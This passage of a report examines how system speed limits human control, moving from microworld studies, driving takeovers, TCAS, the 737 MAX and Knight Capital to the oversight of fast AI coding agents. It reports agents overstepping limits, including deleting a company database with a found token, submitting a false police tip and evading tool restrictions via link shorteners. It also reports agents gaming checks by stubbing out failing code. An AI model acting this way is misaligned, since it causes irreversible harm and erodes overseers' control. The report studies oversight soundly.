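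Davis and colleagues explain this with event segmentation, the tendency to divide continuous movement into separate events. In their model, a person moves one slider and watches for something to happen. If another slider crosses a threshold during that time, the person infers a link. A smaller movement does not count as an event, so the person infers no link.

The formula shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a person holds X at 100 for 3 seconds, about the average time in the experiment, while Y and Z start at 0. Without noise, they reach these values:

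| Update interval | ω | Y, which X affects directly | Z, which X affects through Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.1 | 96 | 82 |
| 100 ms | 0.05 | 79 | 45 |
| 300 ms | 0.1 | 65 | 26 |
| 300 ms | 0.05 | 40 | 9 |

With a threshold of 50, a person using the fastest system sees both Y and Z respond and infers a direct link to each, but the link to Z is false. In the two middle systems, only Y crosses the threshold, so the person correctly infers a link to Y alone. In the slowest system, neither variable crosses the threshold, so the person avoids the false link but misses the real one.

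Real participants made the effects of their interventions even harder to see in the slow systems. The average distance they moved a slider during an intervention fell from 139 points in the fastest system to 69 in the slowest. They also intervened for about 3 seconds at every speed, although a slow system needs longer to respond.

*The Paradox of Time in Dynamic Causal Systems* (Rehder, Davis and Bramley, 2022), the journal version of the earlier paper, reports on 87 people, apparently the two groups from that paper with 100-millisecond updates. Overall accuracy was 80 per cent with the higher ω and 73 per cent with the lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the trade-off between the two kinds of mistake was clear. The event model described most participants better than a model of an ideal learner or a model of a learner who considers each pair of sliders separately. Rehder and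 colleagues call the event model exploratory, partly because people may give some weight to a movement that falls just short of the threshold.

People may also take longer to recognize a cause when its effect is delayed. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* describes earlier findings that people more readily accept one event as the cause of another when the delay between them is short and reliable. Slowing a system lengthens that delay, even if the person can see every movement.

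### Controlling a system and understanding it

The two sets of experiments slowed their systems differently. A slow trial in the water plant included all the events of a fast one. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, kept every trial at 45 seconds, so a system that updated every 300 milliseconds went through 150 updates instead of 450. Participants therefore had less evidence about the slower systems, and some effects had little time to develop.

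This cannot be the whole explanation, because the slow group in the water plant also saw only a third as many events over its two days of practice, yet it learned more. Davis and colleagues found that slower systems lowered accuracy even after adjusting for the amount of information available. Feedback and repetition may matter more. Participants in the water plant faced the same problem repeatedly and saw how much water they had lost, whereas participants with the sliders had to work out a new system every 45 seconds and never learned whether they were right.

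The experiments also measured different kinds of learning. A person can learn which pump to start in a familiar situation without being able to explain how the system works. Gonzalez cites earlier research in which people who had completed dynamic tasks often could not describe the tasks' key elements. If slow practice mainly adds useful instances to memory, it could improve control without improving causal understanding.

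Gonzalez and Brunstein report two results that fit this distinction. In a simulated medical task, 12 students became better at diagnosing and treating patients over 56 cases, yet in 32 per cent of cases they tested for a symptom that was equally common in all four diseases. The other study shows that extra time does not guarantee that people will understand a changing system. Medical students looked, with no time pressure, at a graph of the fluid entering and leaving a patient's body. More than 95 per cent could say when the inflow was greatest, but only 27 per cent could say when the body held the most fluid.

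Practice may still teach people some of a system's structure. In *Verbal Protocols in Real-Time Dynamic Decision-Making*, Gonzalez asked four people to explain their decisions in the water plant while they watched a replay. The two with more experience seemed more aware of how the amount of water, a tank's position and the time needed to empty it were related. They also waited more between actions and considered later deadlines, while the beginners concentrated on the earliest ones. With only two people in each group, these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their experience.

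The distinction between control and understanding could therefore plausibly reconcile the experiments, but nobody has tested it directly. To test it, one group could practise with the sliders at full speed and another at slow speed, with the slow trials extended to 135 seconds so that both groups saw 450 updates. Both groups would then identify the links and try to hold one slider at a target value at full speed. If slow practice improved only control, the explanation would be much stronger.

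### Slow practice and replay in training

The water-plant results support starting training at a slow pace, without extra tasks, and increasing the speed later. Everyone in the slow group did their last six trials at full speed, so the results are not evidence for training only at a slow pace.

Full-speed practice is especially important when the right moment to act depends on the system's speed. In the water plant, the best order for emptying the tanks is presumably much the same at either pace, so people can learn it at the slower one. But in the runner task, someone who had practised only with the slowest decline would wait too long to act when the decline was fastest.

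Trainees should also practise with varied cases. Gonzalez and Brunstein describe a simulated luggage-screening task in which people who had trained on more diverse targets were better at finding new ones. That experiment did not vary speed, but it suggests that varied practice could address the main weakness of the water-plant training, where every trial contained the same events.

Slow-motion replay might offer some of the same benefits as slow practice, since the viewer does not have to control the system while learning from it. The closest evidence is an experiment that Gonzalez describes in the chapter on decision-making games. One group alternated between doing a trial and watching a replay of it, while another watched a replay of a highly skilled participant. After the replays stopped, only the second group did better than people who had seen none. The instance-based explanation is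 that rewatching their own mediocre decisions strengthens people's memory of them, whereas an expert's replay gives them better instances to store. The experiment did not compare replay speeds, so it does not show whether slow motion would help.

People may also overestimate how much a replay helps them. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes asked 35 people to watch for important changes among about 50 simulated aircraft. After an interruption, some could replay what they had missed at 20 times normal speed. Those with the replay were slower to report changes than people with no aid, but they kept using it, about 30 times per scenario. People with a written list of the changes were fastest. The study tested aids for live monitoring rather than training, and each version had only about seven users.

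A slow-motion replay avoids one problem in the slider experiment because a recording contains every event, however slowly it plays. But it can still spread a cause and its effect so far apart in time that they seem unrelated. Trainers could therefore try showing the same recording twice, first fast enough for trainees to notice that one change follows another, then slowly enough for them to see what happens in between.

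## The time people need to take over from automation

The students in the microworld experiments controlled the system from the start of each trial. A person who supervises automation instead watches, or does something else, until the automation fails or reaches its limits, and then has to control a system that may already be in trouble. They also get little practice, because the automation normally does the work.

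Takeover time is the time between an alert and a person resuming control. Researchers have measured it mostly in driving, because partly automated cars hand control back to the driver. At level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, the driver has to watch the road throughout, but at level 3 they can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request.

### From the alert to steady control

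A takeover has five parts, which can overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel, for instance, while still working out what is wrong.

| Part | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | hears the alert and looks up | time until the eyes are on the road |
| Understanding | finds the hazard and the other cars | time until a mirror check |
| Choosing | decides whether to brake or change lane | nothing directly |
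| Acting | moves hands and feet to the controls, then brakes or steers | time until hands are on the wheel, time until the first input |
| Stabilising | brings the car to a safe speed and position | harshness of braking and steering, closest approach to a collision |

Most studies measure take-over time only up to the driver's first input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a common criterion for that input, a steering wheel turn of 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of 10 per cent of its travel. The published figures therefore leave out the time spent stabilising the vehicle. They may also leave out much of the time spent understanding the situation and choosing a response, because a driver can turn the wheel or press the brake before understanding what is happening.

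The first movement comes early because it requires little knowledge of the situation. A driver can grab the wheel in response to almost any alert, but must know whether the next lane is free before steering around a stopped lorry. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers with more time often check their mirrors and adjust their posture first, so they take longer to take over but probably do so more safely.

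### Measured times in driving

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Zhang and colleagues give no overall median, but in the 14 studies that reported both, means were about 12 per cent higher than medians, which suggests an overall median of about 2.4 seconds.

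The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, shows how takeover time rises with available time:

| Available time | Mean takeover time | Time left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
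| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers used between 38 and 51 per cent of the time they had. These figures come from different experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within experiments, where drivers with more time took over 1.35 seconds later on average. Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers, although reactions generally slow with age.

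The effect of distraction depends largely on whether the driver is holding a device. Within experiments, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, while looking at a mounted screen or doing another hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. Moving the arms from a phone to the wheel seems to take longer than noticing and processing the alert. Drivers whose eyes were closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task, though this figure comes from five or fewer studies.

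Tasks that occupied only the driver's hearing or thoughts had no significant effect on takeover time. This does not show that such tasks are safe, because takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input. A driver absorbed in a phone call may brake as promptly as other drivers and still know less about the surrounding traffic.

Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions, many of the averages include practised takeovers. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for six months may be slower than those averages.

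*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a newer review of 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7 per cent reduction in takeover time. It associates head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with a 14.8 per cent reduction. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from alerts, 0.58 seconds, or roughly a fifth of the average takeover time. The newer review also links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer when there was traffic. Both results are possible, because traffic gives a driver more to look at but can also make the situation feel more urgent. An engineer could not safely rely on these figures for a particular car and road.

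### The slowest drivers

The average takeover time is a poor guide to safety, because the drivers who crash are mostly those who respond much later than average. Takeover times are skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Suppose a car gives drivers 7 seconds, and they take 3.04 seconds on average, as in the table. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a standard choice for skewed data, and the mean is 12.3 per cent above the median, about 2.4 per cent of drivers will not have braked or steered when the 7 seconds run out. Some of the others will have touched the controls too late to avoid the hazard.

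The curve is an assumption, and the real tail could be thinner or fatter. The published data probably look too favourable because the averages exclude drivers who did not respond at all. If nineteen drivers take 3 seconds and the twentieth never responds, the reported mean is 3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation was strongly correlated with the mean (r = 0.82), so a condition that slows the average driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers by more. The researchers warn that their results cannot be used to determine how much time is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. One earlier review judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that 10 seconds was adequate.

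### Five seconds to avoid a collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues commands such as climb, descend or level off when one comes too close. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, explain that TCAS times its commands on the assumption that pilots start to respond after 5 seconds and then accelerate the aircraft vertically at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

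That acceleration changes vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. A pilot in level flight who receives a command to descend at 1,500 feet a minute therefore needs

5 + 1,500 ÷ 483 = 8.1 seconds

to comply fully. If the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when the command comes, the pilot has to reverse the climb first, and the total rises to 11.2 seconds.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace to study how pilots responded to 1,176 commands that lasted at least 8 seconds. They judged the responses in two ways. Under the stricter method, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. Under the other, they checked whether it had changed its vertical speed as much as it could have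 in the time available, given the 5-second delay and the standard acceleration.

| Share of commands followed correctly | After 8 s | After 12 s |
|---|---|---|
| Required vertical speed reached | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allowing for delay and acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |

By the more lenient method, pilots in another 31.4 per cent of cases had begun the right manoeuvre by 8 seconds but done too little. Most pilots had therefore started to respond, as most drivers do. Pilots did worst with climb and descend commands, following no more than 33 per cent correctly at any of the times measured, whichever method was used.

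Pilots may fail to comply for reasons other than slow reactions. Londner and Moss note that pilots in the United States may disregard a command if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep a safe distance, or if they think that obeying would be dangerous. One analysis they cite found that in 51 per cent of cases the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Many pilots may have understood the command in time and decided against it, so the compliance figures do not directly measure reaction time. The radar data were also updated only every 4 seconds, which is coarse for a test of compliance at 8 seconds.

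The assumption is still unsafe for a designer, who needs to know what the aircraft will do, whatever the pilot's reason. Londner and Moss simulated dangerous encounters using a model in which the chance of a pilot responding depended on the circumstances. They concluded that the standard models may underestimate the risk of collision. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air-traffic research body, simulated automatic responses and found that they made TCAS significantly safer if they began within 4 seconds.

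### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

A TCAS command specifies the action to take, but Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to work out what was wrong as well as respond to it. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but as long as the false reading continued, MCAS started again 5 seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser.

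The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assessment after two crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing had made on the basis of government guidance:

1. Pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
2. Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
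3. Pilots would take immediate action to reduce the extra force on the controls.
4. Pilots would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Nobody could compare "immediate" with a distribution of measured response times, because it does not specify a number of seconds. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. In service, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about disagreeing speed and altitude readings, so crews had to recognise the stabiliser problem amid several alerts that the test pilots did not face.

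Three crews encountered the fault in flight, and each responded differently. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several of the trim movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, and used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. The captain then turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return, and turned the trim off again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight.

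A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight. They countered the first two movements and then extended the flaps for almost 2 minutes. MCAS worked only with the flaps fully retracted, so this should have stopped it, but the crew retracted them again. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The pilots countered each movement, though not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

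The Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed all 157 people on board. The first MCAS movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it about 3 seconds after it ended. The crew soon discussed the cutout switches and seem to have used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS made one more movement.

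The NTSB based this account on preliminary accident reports and noted that design, training and earlier experience can all affect how pilots respond. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots. The second Lion Air crew reacted quickly enough to counter MCAS for minutes but did not diagnose the problem. In a study that timed the first input, their response would have looked like a successful takeover. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches, but this did not stabilise the aircraft.

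### No credit for the first half-hour

Nuclear regulators start from a much more cautious assumption. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* that a plant should stay within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the first indication that it needs protection, without relying on operators. Engineers call this giving no credit for operator action. Operators can still act during that time, and the guide covers such actions, but the safety case should not depend on them.

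American nuclear standards set time requirements for particular operator actions. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) allowed designers to rely on an operator action only if it met a time test. Otherwise they had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

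If crews differ as widely as Chang reported, one crew in twenty would need at least 30 minutes for a task that takes a typical crew five. The British figure of 30 minutes is therefore a reasonable allowance for slow crews, whereas the 5 seconds in TCAS is the time for a pilot who responds as trained.

Aircraft designers cannot copy the nuclear rule directly. Automatic systems can shut down a reactor and start its emergency cooling, but an airliner has no equivalent state in which it can stay until its crew responds. When two aircraft are on a collision course, there is also far less than half an hour to respond. Engineers can still use the rule to test a design by asking what will happen if nobody responds in time.

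### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no automatic protection of this kind on the morning of 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, but left the code in place. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop at that point, and Knight did not retest it after the change.

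In July 2012, Knight installed new code on its SMARS servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders.

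In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. That averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, although the SEC does not say how the loss built up.

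When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the buildup came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm when the position passed it, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

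The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. That code had kept flagged orders away from Power Peg. Without it, the same flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders set off the runaway trading. Undoing the latest change is nonetheless a sensible first step when software fails just after an update.

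This was an action-oriented strategy poorly suited to the conditions. Unlike a wrong treatment in the runner task, the wrong correction at Knight added to the damage it was meant to stop. The position was already growing so fast that the staff would have found it hard to notice the extra damage.

Knight's staff had also missed an earlier warning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had nearly 90 minutes from the first e-mail to prevent any loss.

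### Too fast or too opaque

Knight's losses look like a clear case of a machine that was too fast for its supervisors, but the speed of the trading explains only part of them. A system is too fast to react to if a person who already knows what to do still cannot do it in time. It is too opaque to diagnose in time if the person could have acted soon enough but takes too long to find out what is wrong. If the time to act includes everything in required time except diagnosis, the two conditions are

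too fast: time to act > available time

too opaque: time to act ≤ available time < time to diagnose + time to act.

Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS from the market without understanding Power Peg. If disconnecting it had taken one minute, and the trades had come at an even rate, Knight would have made about 90,000 unwanted trades instead of 4 million. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, the staff acted as though they had to finish diagnosing the problem before disconnecting SMARS.

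Whether a person could have intervened in time depends on which harm Knight wanted to avoid. At its average rate of growth, the unwanted position would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that fast, however clear the screen, so enforcing the limit required an automatic control, like the automatic trading pauses that exchanges use. A person could have prevented most of the $460 million loss, but only if they were allowed to stop the system before they understood what was wrong.

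A collision-avoidance command specifies the pilot's action, leaving almost nothing to diagnose. If two aircraft are 6 seconds apart when the command comes, a pilot who needs 8.1 seconds to comply fully cannot do so in time, even with a better explanation on the display.

Speed can also make a system harder to diagnose, as it did on the 737 MAX. The second Lion Air crew could react fast enough to counter each MCAS movement, but MCAS started again 5 seconds after each correction. The pilots had to look for the cause in those gaps while several other alerts distracted them. An overseer faces a similar problem when working out what a group of AI agents has done while the agents keep acting.

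## Human oversight when AI agents act faster than people decide

An overseer is the person responsible for approving, monitoring, correcting or stopping an automated system. In each decision cycle, the overseer notices a situation, understands it, decides what to do and acts. If a cycle takes a minute and an AI agent acts every six seconds, the agent takes ten actions before the overseer has responded to the first. How much this matters depends on what those actions do and on how the overseer is supposed to control the agent.

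### Three forms of oversight

An overseer can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What the agent does meanwhile | What changes when the agent is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | waits for an answer | more requests arrive, so the overseer spends less time on each or holds the agent up |
| Watching with the power to interrupt | keeps working | more happens before the overseer can step in |
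| Reviewing afterwards | has finished or moved on | there is more to read, and later work may depend on a mistake |

Requiring approval for every action works like Größler's event-driven simulators, in which nothing happens until the player presses a button. The overseer can take an hour over one action, and the agent will wait. The time pressure comes from the number of requests and from wanting the work finished. Watching an agent work is fully a dynamic decision task, because the agent carries on while the overseer thinks. When the overseer reviews finished work, the situation does not change unless the agent is still running or other people have begun to use what it produced.

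Many products combine approval, interruption and review. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before running a command. The user can also interrupt it and read the finished code.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour, an automatic filter flags 5 per cent of them for review, and each review takes 3 minutes. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Every hour then brings

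600 × 0.05 × 3 = 90 minutes of reviewing.

An overseer working without breaks reviews 20 flagged actions an hour while 30 arrive. After eight hours, 80 are waiting, and someone reviewing them in order will take four hours to reach the newest.

The overseer could keep up on average if the filter flagged only 3.3 per cent of actions, or if each review took 2 minutes. But flags do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly 3 minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

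wait = 3 × ρ ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes,

where ρ is the share of the overseer's time that reviewing takes up. With 18 flags an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is 13.5 minutes. An agent that carries on regardless takes another 135 actions in that time, so even an overseer with some time to spare is usually looking at the past.

If the agent stops at every flag instead, no backlog can form. But it works for 2 minutes on average and then waits 3 minutes for an answer, so its output falls from 600 actions an hour to 240.

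### How many agents one person can manage

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated how many robots one operator can handle:

number of machines = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once. If each robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can manage five, because while one robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to four others.

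The formula also applies to agents that stop at every flag. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of 5 per cent flagged and 3 minutes per review, and varies only the agent's speed.

| Actions an hour | Average time between flags | Agents one person can manage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 minutes | 7.7 |
| 600 | 2 minutes | 1.7 |
| 6,000 | 12 seconds | 1.1 |

The estimate cannot fall below one, but in the last row the single agent spends about 94 per cent of its time waiting. Making it faster would add almost nothing to its output.

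Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that two agents never need attention at once and that the operator can switch between them instantly. If the operator needs a minute to remember what an agent was doing, the value in the middle row falls from 1.7 to 1.5. The formula also assumes that a neglected machine does no harm, which is reasonable for a robot that stands still when it gets stuck but not for an agent that tries something else.

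### What people approve

An overseer with too many requests can save time by reading each one less carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. This alone is not evidence of carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when a single decision covers a large piece of work. Many of those rejections may be because users prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

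A better test of attention is whether people notice a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

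This resembles the cry-wolf effect. When a tester meets the dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, fewer than 2 per cent of the prompts so far were worth refusing. The decline may also have another cause, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Willison (2026), who commented on the study from outside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent.

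Anthropic mentions no deadline for answering a prompt. If there was none, most testers approved the dangerous command without the kind of time pressure Kerstholt's participants faced. The agent's speed matters indirectly here, because a fast agent produces many prompts and people stop reading them. A direct test of time pressure would give some testers a few seconds to answer and others unlimited time.

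Users also reduce the number of prompts they see. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. This is understandable given the fan-out table, because someone who answers every prompt loses much of the speed they use the agent for.

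### Watching and interrupting

People who use Claude Code for longer tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

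Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. The pattern also doesn't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous action in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

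The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute would usually come back to finished work. The longest turns give the user more time to intervene but also many more actions to follow. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. At 600 actions an hour, a 45-second turn contains seven or eight actions and a 45-minute turn contains 450.

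People also supervise a smaller share of actions when the work is complex. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as the backlog calculation would predict.

An overseer can prevent harm only by interrupting an agent in time. In April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single command removed the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

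Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirmed the deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token, a stored credential that lets a program issue commands, gave access to the whole account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it did so as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's system accepted the command as it would from any authorised program and carried it out at once, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data from its own copies.

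Nine seconds is longer than most drivers need to touch the controls after a takeover alert, but the PocketOS overseer had no alert. If the nine seconds cover everything from the start of the attempt to the deletion, a person would have had to be watching the right window, understand the command and stop the agent before it sent the command. After that, stopping the agent could not have saved the database. The system was too fast, in the sense used for Knight Capital, because a clearer display would not have helped someone who looked up five seconds later.

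### A million lines of code in 11 days

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards removes the need to react within seconds, but a fast agent can produce more than anyone can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner used Claude to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

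The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2,500 hours, or more than 60 working weeks, to read them all. The reviewer would need over three hours to read each minute of peak output.

Sumner therefore supervised the process that produced the code and read only part of the result. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Bun also had existing tests with more than a million individual checks. Sumner monitored the agents' output, read a lot of the new code beside the old, and changed their instructions when the same mistake kept appearing. At one point, when functions would not compile, the agents were replacing them with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions, and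 a few hours later the agents had stopped doing this.

The translation from Zig to Rust is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all of which the team has fixed. Most of these errors came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a result and performed a necessary action. Zig always ran the action, but Rust omitted the whole line from the released version of the program. A tired person comparing the two files could easily have missed this, so reading every line would not necessarily have prevented the mistakes.

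Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. There may also be regressions that nobody has found yet. The task was unusually easy to check because the new program's behavior could be compared with the old one's, and few overseers have a million ready-made tests for an agent's work.

The agents' speed caused one problem. About two minutes into the first full run, they began issuing version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands before the work resumed. The rest of the code could wait for review because nobody depended on it yet. Even when Sumner merged it into the main version of Bun, he was not confident enough to release it.

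Other projects check agents' code less. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3 per cent had no human reviewer registered on GitHub, the site where the code was stored. The median time to acceptance was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 25 minutes for Claude Code. The sample is small, and the person who accepted a change may have read it without registering as a reviewer. Still, someone reading 400 lines an hour would get through only about 73 lines in 11 minutes.

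### A false police tip and 81 days of delay

Some agent mistakes do harm slowly but go uncorrected because nobody notices them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a website run by the Philadelphia police, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

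The police learned of the false homicide tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it, which was most of the delay (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

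Nobody was looking, so an agent that worked a hundred times more slowly would have caused the same problem, and an overseer with perfect reflexes would not have helped. Kerstholt's students started late even though they could see the runner's fitness falling. In the Philadelphia case, noticing took nearly all of the required time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such cases into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That judgement doesn't cover cases it hasn't found, which could take a long time to surface, as the 81 days suggest.

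### The argument from microworlds to AI agents

The case for applying the microworld results to AI agents has four premises:

1. Overseeing an agent is a dynamic decision task.
2. In dynamic decision tasks, people lose control more often as the system speeds up, because they cannot speed up in proportion.
3. Agents are fast enough that required time regularly exceeds available time.
4. The limits that hold people back in microworlds also hold back overseers at work.

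If all four are true, overseers will lose control of agents more often as agents become faster, unless someone changes the arrangement.

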